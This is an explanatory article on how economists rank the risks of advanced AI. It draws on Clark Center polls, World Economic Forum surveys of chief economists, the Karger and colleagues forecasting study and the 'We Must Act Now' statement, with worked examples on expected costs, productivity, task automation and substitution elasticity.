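# How economists rank the risks of advanced AI

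## What it means for economists to rank AI risks

Economists who study advanced artificial intelligence worry about some of its risks more than others. Most put lost jobs, rising inequality, concentrated markets and disappointing productivity near the top. Runaway economic growth, loss of human control over AI systems and human extinction usually rank lower, if economists mention them at all.

Economists have seldom had to rank AI risks against one another, so observers mostly infer the order from polls that take one risk at a time, forecasts of growth and employment, and the subjects on which economists publish. The World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists Warn Global Growth Under Strain from Trade Policy Shocks* (2025) reports one exception, in which chief economists ranked disinformation above market power. However, the question concerned risks to sustained growth, so it largely left out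 harms that mainly affect other things.

### Four meanings of a ranking

Someone who calls job loss a bigger risk than extinction may mean that it is more likely, that it would do more damage, that governments can do more about it, or that it gets more attention from researchers. These criteria can produce different rankings. In a hypothetical example, AI has a 60 percent chance of cutting the pay of 20 million American workers by $6,000 a year for ten years, and a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone.

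By likelihood the wage loss comes first, 600 times over. By size it comes a distant second. The lost pay adds up to $1.2 trillion. To put a money figure on deaths, economists use the value of a statistical life, the sum that cost-benefit analysts assign to preventing one expected death, about $10 million in the United States. For 340 million Americans that makes $3,400 trillion, before counting anyone abroad or anyone not yet born. (Economists dispute whether a figure drawn from small risks to individuals carries over to the death of everyone.)

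Risk managers commonly multiply the chance of a harm by its size. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes acting in proportion to severity and likelihood. By that rule, the expected cost is $0.72 trillion for the wage loss and $3.4 trillion for extinction. The two would be equal if the chance of extinction were about 1 in 4,700. So an economist who puts that chance at 1 in 1,000 will rank extinction above the wage loss, while one who puts it at 1 in 10,000 will do the reverse, even if they agree on everything else.

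Policy can change the ranking again. A program that prevents 25% of the expected wage loss saves $180 billion. Safety rules that remove 1% of the extinction risk save $34 billion, and rules that remove 10% save $340 billion. Whether the next dollar should go toward preventing wage loss or extinction therefore depends on how well the safety rules work.

As for research attention, *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for economists entering the field, says that much of the literature treats AI as a matter of labor economics. (Transformative AI is AI able to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) The guide suggests this is partly because economists like to study trade-offs, and a model that ends in existential catastrophe may be hard to publish. If so, the number of papers on wages partly reflects what journals accept.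 The guide also counts a shortage of other researchers as a reason to take up a problem, so a small number of papers on extinction can indicate that economists give it low priority and also be a reason to give it higher priority.

Survey rankings also change with the measure used. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in AI risk, not a panel of economists, about 24 risks over five years. Competitive races between developers tied for the highest average severity. The specialists gave concentration of power a higher chance of catastrophe than races, 18.0 percent against 16.6 percent, though the margins of error were wide and overlapped. When they assumed cost-effective countermeasures, the figure for races fell to 7 percent, while the figure for inequality and unemployment stayed at 11 percent. Overreliance on AI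 ranked eighth among the panel's top concerns and twentieth by severity.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk is, and they note that high figures have more room to fall. They count an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The hypothetical wage loss above, at $120 billion a year, would therefore qualify in its first year and be placed in the same category as the deaths of a million people.

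### Three kinds of evidence

**Panel polls** count opinions on a fixed statement. The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asks prominent economists whether they agree, for example, that AI will substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years, and weights each answer by the respondent's stated confidence. It asked the panelists about market power in a separate poll. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economy* (Ilzetzki and Jain, 2023) reports an earlier European panel's predictions about growth and unemployment.

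Such polls show how many economists hold a belief and how firmly. They don't rank harms, since a panelist may agree with two statements and think one outcome far worse. They also don't define "substantial" numerically. None of the questions mentions loss of control or extinction, so the panelists weren't asked to rate either. Panelists sometimes compare harms in their written comments. Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley, for example, told the Kent Clark Center that she was more confident of rising inequality than of rising unemployment, which compares how likely the two are but not how harmful they would be.

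**Numerical forecasts** replace vague words such as "substantial" with figures that anyone can check later. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and other groups about growth, productivity, labor force participation and the concentration of wealth. Respondents gave a middle estimate and, for some questions, a low and a high one, with a 10 percent chance that the result would fall below the low estimate and a 10 percent chance that it would fall above the high one. They gave both all-things-considered forecasts, which are what they expected to happen, and conditional forecasts, which are what they would expect if a stated scenario, such as very rapid AI progress, came true. An economist can give a grim conditional forecast and still worry little about it because the scenario seems unlikely.

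Forecasts of this kind give little information about rare disasters. If 10 of 69 economists expected the economy to collapse and the other 59 expected ordinary growth, the median would show ordinary growth. A respondent who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction can also leave it out of all three estimates without contradicting themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, reports that some economists named existential risk (the risk of extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe) in their written reasons, but the growth forecasts include no separate number for it.

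Published models and essays show economists' reasoning about AI risks. A model can establish how a harm might come about and what assumptions that would require, but it cannot by itself show how likely those assumptions are to hold. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, reviews the growth models and finds their results radically sensitive to their assumptions. An essay can state its author's priorities, but the people who write essays about AI are not a representative sample of the profession. Joint letters are worded carefully because many people have to agree to sign them. The letter behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) named large-scale job displacement as a risk, AP reported, without ranking it against others.

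### Growth, income and work

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year, and real GDP removes the effect of inflation. Small differences in its growth rate compound. An economy of 100 that grows 2.5 percent a year reaches 185 after 25 years (100 × 1.025²⁵). At 3.5 percent it reaches 236, a little over a quarter more. The Forecasting Research Institute puts U.S. GDP in 2050 at $54.7 trillion with the faster growth and $43.7 trillion with the slower. A one-point disagreement among economists about annual growth is therefore large, even though it sounds modest next to explosive growth, commonly defined as 30 percent a year or more. At 30 percent, the economy of 100 would pass 70,000 in 25 years.

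Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labor and capital. To find its growth, economists subtract the contributions of added capital and labor from the growth of output. Suppose output grows 2.5 percent, capital 3 percent and hours worked 0.5 percent, and that owners of capital receive 40 percent of income and workers 60 percent. Then TFP growth is 2.5 − (0.4 × 3) − (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.0 percent. A boom in building data centers can raise GDP by adding capital without raising TFP, which is one reason economists can see heavy AI investment and still worry about productivity.

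The 60 percent in that sum is the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. If income rises from 100 to 120 while the labor share falls from 60 to 50 percent, workers still receive 60, and the owners of capital and firms receive the whole gain.

The unemployment rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. If 59 out of 100 adults work, 3 are looking for work and 38 do neither, the labor force participation rate is 62 percent and the unemployment rate is 3 out of 62, or 4.8 percent. If AI then eliminates five jobs and those five people look for work, unemployment rises to 12.9 percent. If they give up looking instead, it rises only to 5.3 percent, and participation falls to 57 percent. Erik Hurst of Chicago told the Kent Clark Center that labor-displacing technologies have historically reduced participation rather than raised unemployment, and James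 Stock of Harvard thought AI was more likely to do the same. An economist can therefore disagree with a statement about unemployment and still expect many people to lose their livelihoods.

An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside a decision. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion by releasing a system early, at a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $5 trillion of damage to others. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the release is profitable for the developer unless the law makes it pay. Saeri and colleagues describe the same problem in reverse, where a developer that slows down for safety is at a competitive disadvantage while the benefit goes to society at large. The standard remedies are liability, regulation and compulsory insurance, which in principle apply to a catastrophe as they do to pollution, although no court could collect damages after extinction.

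### Tasks and substitution

Most economic work on AI and jobs uses a task model, in which people or machines do each of the many tasks that produce output. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. Ruan traces this model to the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who separate three effects. Displacement takes tasks away from workers. The productivity effect raises demand for the remaining human work as costs fall and output grows. Reinstatement creates new tasks for people.

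For example, a translation agency that handles 100 documents a month, each requiring ten one-hour tasks, needs 1,000 hours of work. If AI takes over four of the tasks, the agency needs only 600 hours for the same number of documents. If lower prices then raise demand to 130 documents, it needs 780 hours. If checking the AI's drafts also adds a one-hour task to each document, it needs 910 hours, which is still less than before. At 150 documents, it would need 1,050 hours and would be hiring. Whether AI destroys or creates work therefore depends on how strongly customers respond and how many new tasks appear, so Karger and colleagues describe the predictions of standard models for employment as ambiguous in the short run. For the same reason, the number of tasks AI could perform, which researchers call exposure, is not a forecast of job losses.

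How much the whole economy gains depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input holds output back, but if it is above 1, more of the plentiful input can largely make up for the shortage.

Consider an economy with two equally important tasks, one done by machines (M) and one by people (H). With an elasticity of σ, a standard formula for output is

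Y = (½Mʳ + ½Hʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

(At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of M × H.) Both tasks start at 1, so output is 1. AI then multiplies the machine task while the human task stays as it was:

| Elasticity | Output when M = 10 | Output when M = 100 | Output when M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

In the top row, the human task is a bottleneck, or weak link, so output can at most double however fast the machines become, while output in the bottom row can grow without limit.

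The elasticity also determines how income is divided. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, people start with half of all income. When M reaches 100, their share rises to 99 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and falls to 9 percent at an elasticity of 2. Their pay rises in both cases, from 0.5 to about 2.0 in the first and to 2.75 in the second, where output grows enough to outweigh their smaller share. A falling labor share therefore doesn't imply falling wages. Economists who think the elasticity is low have reason to expect disappointing growth and well-paid human work, while those who think it is high have reason to expect fast growth and a shrinking labor share.

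All of this assumes that people keep the second task. If machines also take over that task and do 100 times as much of both, total output rises a hundredfold at any elasticity, and workers may receive none of the income from either task.

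## What polls, joint statements and published lists show

The task model leaves open whether AI will raise or lower demand for human work, and economists disagree about which will happen. Polls are the simplest record of how many take each side, but they cover only a few subjects, so they provide only limited evidence of how economists rank AI's risks.

### The Clark Center's panels

The Kent Clark Center (the Clark Center) polls a US panel and a European panel. Together they have more than 80 members, according to the Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*. Because the same people vote on one subject after another, results from different years are roughly comparable, although the Center has replaced some members since 2023.

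Panelists can agree, strongly agree, disagree or strongly disagree with a statement, or vote "uncertain". They also rate their confidence on a scale up to 10 and can add a comment. The Center weights votes by confidence, so a vote at 8 counts four times as much as a vote at 2, even if it is a vote for "uncertain". In 2023 Caroline Hoxby of Stanford voted "uncertain" with a confidence of 10, and explained that she was confident the matter was uncertain. A large "uncertain" share can therefore come from panelists who firmly believe that nobody can know yet.

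Since September 2022 the Center has used "substantial" to mean an effect large enough to matter for the behavior in question, so each panelist decides how large that is. A panelist who expects AI to raise the unemployment rate by one percentage point and another who expects ten can both call the increase substantial.

The table gives the main results as weighted percentages. The shares for 2023 and 2024 come from multiplying each listed vote by its stated confidence.

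| Date | Panel | Statement, shortened | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | US | AI will substantially raise income growth between about 2033 and 2053 | 46 | 50 | 4 |
| 2023 | Europe | Same statement | 42 | 53 | 5 |
| Probably 2024 | US | Deploying AI is a better way to assess its harms than slowing it | 24 | 40 | 36 |
| Probably 2024 | Europe | Slowing AI is a better way to assess its harms than deploying it | 29 | 37 | 34 |
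| Late 2025 | US | AI will substantially raise income growth within ten years | 46 | 47 | 8 |
| Late 2025 | Europe | Same statement | 44 | 50 | 6 |
| May 2026 | US | AI will substantially raise unemployment within ten years | 9 | 66 | 25 |
| May 2026 | US | AI will reduce the earnings potential of many high-skilled workers | 51 | 36 | 13 |

### Growth

The 2023 statement concerned real income per person in the United States and Western Europe. In the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, 18 American panelists agreed before weighting, 19 were uncertain and only William Nordhaus of Yale disagreed. On the center's European panel, 17 agreed with the same statement and 21 were uncertain. Nicholas Bloom of Stanford strongly disagreed, with the highest confidence, arguing that growth has slowed since the 1950s despite many remarkable inventions. Asked whether AI would do substantially more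 for growth than the internet had, 25 of 38 Americans and 31 of 39 Europeans were uncertain.

The Center asked about growth again in late 2025, before the large advances in AI of 2026. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports that agreement had hardly changed. But the new statement covered the next ten years, while the old one covered two decades starting in 2033. Similar support for a much earlier effect suggests that the panelists had become more optimistic about timing.

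Individual economists changed their answers in both directions. Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute was uncertain in 2023 and agreed in 2025, giving better than even odds that AI would add half a percentage point or more to productivity growth. Daron Acemoglu of MIT went from uncertain to disagreeing, arguing that the applications needed for large gains did not exist yet and that complex organizations would take time to adopt them. Antonio Fatás of INSEAD told the Clark Center that growth would probably be higher, but not by a large amount, so "substantial" was the key word.

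These results only weakly support the idea that economists rank disappointing productivity among their top worries. Fewer than one in ten disagreed with the optimistic statement. Half were uncertain, though, and the Center did not ask how bad it would be if the gains failed to arrive.

### Jobs, pay and education

The oldest of these polls on unemployment dates from May 2023, when the Centre for Macroeconomics and the Centre for Economic Policy Research surveyed a separate European panel. Ilzetzki and Jain report that 63 percent of the 29 respondents expected AI to have no effect on unemployment in high-income countries over the next decade, while 27 percent expected a rise and two people expected a fall. More than half had little confidence in their answers. Cédric Tille of the Graduate Institute in Geneva thought AI might have a limited effect on unemployment but a large one on income inequality.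 On growth, 64 percent of 27 respondents thought AI would bring global growth to between 4 and 6 percent a year, compared with an average of 4 percent in past decades, and the rest expected no significant effect.

In late 2025 the Clark Center asked its European panel whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in the United States and Western Europe within ten years. In his comment, Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics saw little evidence, in theory or in data, that faster productivity growth raises unemployment. Blanchard replied that history might not be a guide this time. Elias Papaioannou of London Business School was unsure about unemployment but firmly expected labor force participation to fall. Pol Antras of Harvard expected some effect on labor markets but could not tell whether it would mean more job changes, more unemployment or lower participation.

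The US panel voted on unemployment in May 2026 (Chicago Booth Review, *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market*, 2026). As the table shows, two-thirds of panelists were uncertain whether unemployment would rise substantially, and more of the rest rejected that prediction than accepted it. Eric Maskin of Harvard was sure that many jobs would disappear but did not know how many new ones would replace them.

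The panelists were more willing to predict harm to particular groups. In the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026), half agreed that AI would hurt the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, and 69 percent agreed that it would make the returns to investment in education substantially less certain. Part of the difference comes from the wording. A panelist who expects one in ten lawyers to lose income and the rest to gain can agree with the statement on earnings, but would agree with the one on unemployment only if they expected a change across the whole economy. Robert Shimer of Chicago agreed that high-skilled workers would lose, and added that others would benefit. Acemoglu was uncertain, because there was little evidence outside coding and because displaced high-skilled workers might take jobs from less skilled ones.

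A smaller survey the next month produced a similar split. Platformer reported that *The Wall Street Journal* had asked 16 leading economists about AI and jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net growth.

### Market power

The Clark Center put three statements about competition to both panels, probably in 2023. The first was that AI would substantially increase market power problems in digital markets. The second was that it would give new firms a real opening in previously concentrated markets, and the third was that a handful of players would dominate the AI industry itself.

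*Is AI Different?*, from the Kent Clark Center, reports that the panels broadly expected a concentrated industry whose firms hold much market power, but with room for entrants that had no earlier position in digital markets. Jonathan Levin of Stanford told the center that both could be true because a few firms might control parts of the core technology while applications spread everywhere. Larry Samuelson of Yale was less hopeful about the entrants, since large technology companies have been good at buying them. Nordhaus thought entry was cheap enough to threaten the established firms, and cited the alarm at Google over new AI products.

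Economists had more to go on here than they did with unemployment. Several panelists reasoned from search engines and other digital markets, where large scale and large user bases had already produced dominant firms. (At the Center's October 2025 conference, participants were still unsure whether chipmakers, model developers or sellers of applications would end up with the power.)

The panels also considered antitrust investigations of the dominant AI firms as a remedy. In the US regulation poll, which probably dates from 2024, 13 panelists agreed that such investigations would promote competition and innovation, 7 disagreed and 18 were uncertain. Nine agreed that the investigations would substantially lower prices, and 10 disagreed. The European panel voted on a weaker claim, that the American investigations were warranted. There, 30 of 39 agreed and one disagreed, the largest majority for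 any AI statement in these polls.

### Whether to slow AI down

The same regulation polls contain the Center's only statements about harm in general. In the Clark Center's *Regulating AI*, the American panelists voted on whether market deployment was a better way to assess AI's potential harms than trying to slow research and implementation. Eight agreed, 11 disagreed, 17 were uncertain, two had no opinion and eight did not answer. Weighting by confidence moves the result further against deployment, because Markus Brunnermeier of Princeton, David Autor and Abhijit Banerjee of MIT and Oliver Hart of Harvard all disagreed with high confidence. Autor wrote that not every dangerous product should go on the market before its risks are assessed. On the other side, Steven Kaplan of Chicago argued that experimentation would happen regardless of regulation.

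The Clark Center reversed the statement for the European panel, so that agreeing meant preferring to slow AI. Ten agreed, 11 disagreed and 18 were uncertain. Each panel leaned slightly against the option it was given. The wording is a simpler explanation for this than greater caution among Americans, though that is also possible. An economist who wants neither a slowdown nor an open market would disagree with both versions. Nordhaus disagreed with the American version, writing that the answer was neither and that AI needed oversight.

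Many of the European objections were also about feasibility. Lubos Pastor of Chicago pointed out that a country can slow only its own development and will then fall behind. Charles Wyplosz of Geneva asked whether anyone could slow progress at all. A panelist with these doubts could be very worried about AI and still vote against slowing it, so the votes are a poor measure of worry.

One European, Silvana Tenreyro of the London School of Economics, did name existential risk. She agreed with slowing AI and cited an argument for it by the Stanford economist Chad Jones. Others mentioned defense applications, disinformation and the parallel with gene editing. Samuelson, who was uncertain, wrote that people had no experience of controlling harms from a technology like AI and no reason to expect the market to control them.

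### The chief economists' list

The World Economic Forum regularly surveys chief economists in the public and private sectors, who are closer to business than the Clark Center's professors. In April 2025 it asked them which risks AI posed to growth. The most common answer was the misuse of AI for disinformation and the destabilization of society (53 percent), followed by rising market power (47 percent) and disruption of existing business models (44 percent). Respondents could evidently pick several answers, since the figures add up to more than 100 percent.

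Job losses did not reach the top three, even though 47 percent of respondents expected AI to cause net job losses over the next decade and only 19 percent expected net gains. Companies that produce more with fewer workers can raise GDP even as people lose their livelihoods, so an economist asked about growth has little reason to put job losses first.

By January 2026, 57 percent of the chief economists surveyed in the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists Perceive Relative Resilience but Remain Concerned about Asset Prices, Debt* (2026) expected net job losses over ten years, and 32 percent expected gains. The share that expected neither had fallen from 34 to 11 percent. Two-thirds expected modest losses within two years.

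That survey covered a risk that the Clark Center's panels had not considered, a fall in the price of AI companies' shares. Fifty-two percent of respondents expected AI-related US stocks to decline within a year, and 74 percent thought that a sharp fall would spread across the global economy. About four in five expected AI to bring productivity gains in the United States and China within two years. But by April, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Economic Outlook Hangs in Balance between Geopolitical Headwinds and AI boost* (2026), respondents expected meaningful gains to take longer in every industry except information technology and education.

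### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a short statement on AI and the economy. Its organizers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, Anton Korinek of Virginia (on leave at the AI company Anthropic), and Tom Cunningham of METR, which evaluates AI models. Two days later it had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios (2026). They ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson on the right. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. People from the AI companies signed as individuals, without committing their employers, according to Silicon Canals.

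The signatories wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the change and steer AI toward complementing people.

The only risk named in the statement is large-scale job displacement. It does not mention inequality, market power, disappointing productivity, misuse, loss of control or extinction, though the word "including" before the example leaves room for them. Some of the organizers went further in their own remarks. Agrawal warned in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement that AI might severely concentrate wealth. Korinek was concerned about speed, since earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt and AI may give them a few years. Axios attributes the broad support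 to the organizers keeping the text tight and vague. Job displacement may therefore have been the risk named because people who agree on little else could all accept it.

John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected to nearly all of this. On X he mocked the idea that policymakers should build guardrails before they know what they are doing, and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. On a Cato Institute podcast, he argued that the signatories admit they do not yet understand AI's effects, so they cannot know which way to steer it. He said governments that steer new technologies usually slow them down to protect someone with political influence, and his examples included nuclear power and Europe's restrictions on genetically modified food. If regulators had to approve AI models before release, he expected them to end up censoring what the models can say. He also thought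 AI companies might welcome such rules as protection from competitors.

Cochrane also rejected job loss as the headline risk. He called it "the non-economist's first worry about any new technology" and said that workers displaced by earlier inventions had found other things to do. He saw wages as the long-run issue and ranked "unknown unknowns" above even cyberattacks. But he would deal with those dangers as they appear, the way aviation became safer, and he wanted anyone proposing regulation to identify a market failure first.

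The second demand is easier to meet than Cochrane suggested because externalities are a standard case of market failure, although the signatories did not make that argument. The comparison with aviation holds for some harms but not others. Engineers could learn from each crash because it harmed only a small part of the world's population. Learning from mistakes in this way suits job losses, which economists can observe and governments can partly compensate, but it fails for any harm too large to correct afterward.

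Acemoglu, who signed, replied to the critics that good AI has to complement people and that this requires a change of direction. He described the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) as "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". On this view, companies are already steering AI, and a government that does not intervene accepts the direction they choose. Acemoglu had also become more worried about jobs, and told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that 10 percent job displacement within a decade was likely.

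The economics writer Noah Smith declined to sign the statement. In *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* (2026), he quotes Acemoglu as saying that he had helped revise the text and could not have signed the first version. Smith's main objection is that inventors cannot tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers or complement them. For example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, but their hiring and salaries then rose. Smith argues that a panel of experts would do no better and would reward and punish lines of research more or less at random. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, DeLong wanted to know who would do the steering and toward what goal. Another critic, in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, kept the call to understand AI but replaced the call to steer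 it with a call to build the ability to respond quickly to problems.

This dispute was mostly about what governments should do, so it is weaker evidence of which harm the participants considered worst. When the critics compared risks, they ranked job loss lower. Smith found no sign of mass job loss in the employment data and thought doing nothing might be the right economic policy, but he called AI a very severe security threat that requires action.

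### Two longer lists

Economists who write at greater length name more risks. Acemoglu's essay *Harms of AI* (2021) covers three kinds of harm. Companies that control data can damage competition, privacy and consumer choice. Excessive automation can push down wages and widen inequality without raising productivity much. AI can also harm political debate, and with it democracy. All of these harms come from how companies and governments use AI, and none depends on AI systems escaping human control.

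In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set out a research agenda for the economics of transformative AI. Its nine main subjects include growth, innovation, the distribution of income, the concentration of decision-making power, and safety and alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The agenda does not rank the subjects, and including a subject shows only that the three economists think it deserves research.

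All three of them later organized "We Must Act Now", which does not mention safety or alignment. They had included the subject in an earlier document addressed to researchers, but this one needed hundreds of signatures, so leaving the subject out is not good evidence that they think the risk is small.

### How the questions shape the ranking

The polls described here contain 15 different Clark Center statements about AI. Six are about market power or antitrust, four about work, pay or education, three about growth, and two about how to assess harms. None is about loss of control or extinction. Ranking risks by how often economists have voted on them would therefore mostly reflect which topics the people who wrote the statements chose.

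Ranking the risks by the share of economists who agree produces a different order. In the May 2026 poll, substantially higher unemployment drew the least agreement of the three harms, well behind lower earnings for high-skilled workers and uncertainty about education. The common view that economists worry most about jobs therefore comes more from the July statement and the number of questions about jobs than from any vote predicting mass unemployment. Rankings also depend on which risks a poll includes. The chief economists put disinformation first when it was a possible answer, but the Clark Center has not polled its panels on it.

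Economists might not rank extinction highly even if someone asked. Panelists could have raised it when commenting on the two statements about harm in general, but of the 20 who added a comment, only Tenreyro did. This is weak evidence that they consider it a low priority, because most of those who voted left no comment and the statements were about how to assess harms, which led people to write about markets, regulation and foreign competition.

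A better test would be to ask the same economists how likely and how severe each harm is, as Saeri and colleagues asked specialists in AI risk. Karger and colleagues asked economists for numerical estimates, but not for the chance of a catastrophe.

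## What economists forecast if AI advances slowly or fast

The survey by Karger and colleagues contains economists' most detailed forecasts of AI's effects on growth, jobs and wealth. It separates how capable AI will become from what capable AI would do to the economy, two questions that the Clark Center's polls combine. On average, the economists thought large advances in AI by 2030 were more likely than not, but they still expected an economy much like today's.

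### Who took part and what they were asked

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, before most of 2026's advances in AI. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy (the "AI experts"), 38 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

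The researchers looked for economists among people who had written papers on AI or on growth and technology, speakers at conferences on AI and the economy, and staff at the 100 highest-ranked economics institutions. They also invited Nobel laureates, other very prominent economists and the Clark Center's US panelists, but only two from that group are in the final sample. Of the rest, 43 work on growth and technology and 24 on AI. The economists who answered were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. The researchers reweighted the answers by experience and continent, which changed most results only slightly.

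Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
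- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It shortens years of research to months or days and outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerk. Robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people. The scenarios described what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and the researchers warned respondents that regulation or social norms might delay its use. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent chance, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent. The middle half of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of between about 7 and 20 percent.

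### The forecasts

The table gives the economists' median forecasts in percent. "Expected" means all things considered, and "rapid" means assuming the rapid scenario. The growth rates are averages for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. Ranges run from the median low estimate to the median high estimate.

| Measure | Recent | 2030, expected | 2030, rapid | 2050, expected | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
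| GDP growth | 2.4 | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.0) | 3.3 (1.2 to 5.5) | 2.5 (0.4 to 5.0) | 3.5 (1.0 to 7.0) |
| TFP growth | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Labor force participation | 62.6 | 61.0 (57.3 to 65.0) | 59.3 (54.7 to 62.3) | 58.3 (50.0 to 65.0) | 55.0 (45.5 to 61.0) |
| Unemployment | 4 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Wealth share of the richest tenth | 71.2 | 73.2 (69.0 to 78.0) | 75.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |

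The pooled forecasts for 2050 under rapid AI have standard deviations of 3.8 percentage points for unemployment and 7.6 for the wealth share. Unemployment near 10 percent is therefore well within the range these economists consider possible. The survey did not ask for ranges on TFP.

The expected growth rate of 2.5 percent for 2025–2029 is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that the researchers used for comparison. Even the forecasts for rapid AI progress have precedents, according to Karger and colleagues. The United States last grew by more than 3.5 percent a year over a decade in 1992–2001, labor force participation was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, and the richest tenth last held 80 percent of wealth in 1939. No group's median forecast was close to explosive growth.

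If AI advances rapidly, economists forecast that growth will be 3.5 percent by 2050, AI experts 5.3 percent, superforecasters 4.0 percent and the public 4.5 percent. The figure of around 4 percent in the study's abstract is the median for economists and AI experts together.

The largest change in the economists' forecasts is in work, and most of it does not show up in the unemployment rate. If 55 percent of adults are in the labor force and 6 percent of those are unemployed, just under 52 percent of adults have a job, compared with about 60 percent in early 2025. To estimate how much of this is due to AI, the researchers took the 4.2-percentage-point gap in labor force participation between the slow and rapid scenarios in 2050. Among 270 million adults, that gap is about 11 million people, which they rounded down to 10 million lost jobs.

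The estimate of 10 million assumes that AI displaces hardly anyone in the slow scenario. Economists expected labor force participation of 59.2 percent in that scenario, about three points below the Congressional Budget Office's projection for 2050, which also accounts for an aging population. If AI causes some of that gap, the estimate is too low.

The ranges matter more than the medians for anyone who multiplies the chance of a harm by its size. The economists' pooled forecasts give about a one in seven chance that labor force participation would be below 45 percent in 2050 if AI advances rapidly. That would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce, which has no precedent in the United States.

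### Reasons for caution

In written explanations of their forecasts, economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption of AI. Electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned trade wars, climate change, aging populations, falling immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centers. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

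The blog post *Groupthink*, drafted with AI assistance, points out that these reasons explain different things. A shortage of chips limits the amount of AI that companies can deploy, whereas an aging population offsets gains that AI has already produced. Aging also slows growth whether AI advances slowly or rapidly, so it can help explain why economists forecast only 3.5 percent growth in 2050 with rapid AI, but not why that is only 1.5 points more than they forecast with slow AI. The difference must be small mainly because of adoption and bottlenecks.

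Besides existential risk, some economists mentioned social collapse, war and an economy in which few people work as possible outcomes of rapid AI progress. Because the question was about growth, they raised all of these as things that could reduce GDP. At the other extreme, one economist entered 20 percent growth for a "material utopia" and added that such numbers become somewhat meaningless.

Most respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh everything else. A few doubted that the United States would still exist in such a world, or that its GDP would still be a useful measure.

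### Whether the disagreement is about AI or about the economy

Two economists can disagree about future growth because one expects better AI, or because they expect different results from the same AI. To separate these causes, Karger and colleagues converted each person's low, middle and high estimates into two probability distributions, one for the overall forecast and one for the forecast if AI advances rapidly. They used these distributions and the probability the person gave to rapid AI to calculate the person's implied forecast if progress is slow or moderate. They then pooled the distributions and divided the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into four parts.

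| Source of variance among economists, in percent | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7 | 56.7 |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1 | 39.7 |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Disagreement about the odds of the scenarios | 0.3 | 0.2 |

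Most of the variance comes from uncertainty within individual economists' forecasts. Nearly all the rest comes from disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect the economy, and very little comes from disagreement about how soon that AI will arrive.

Cunningham (2025) had compared 14 published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* and reached the opposite conclusion, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In those forecasts, AI adds between 0.07 and 30 percentage points to annual growth.

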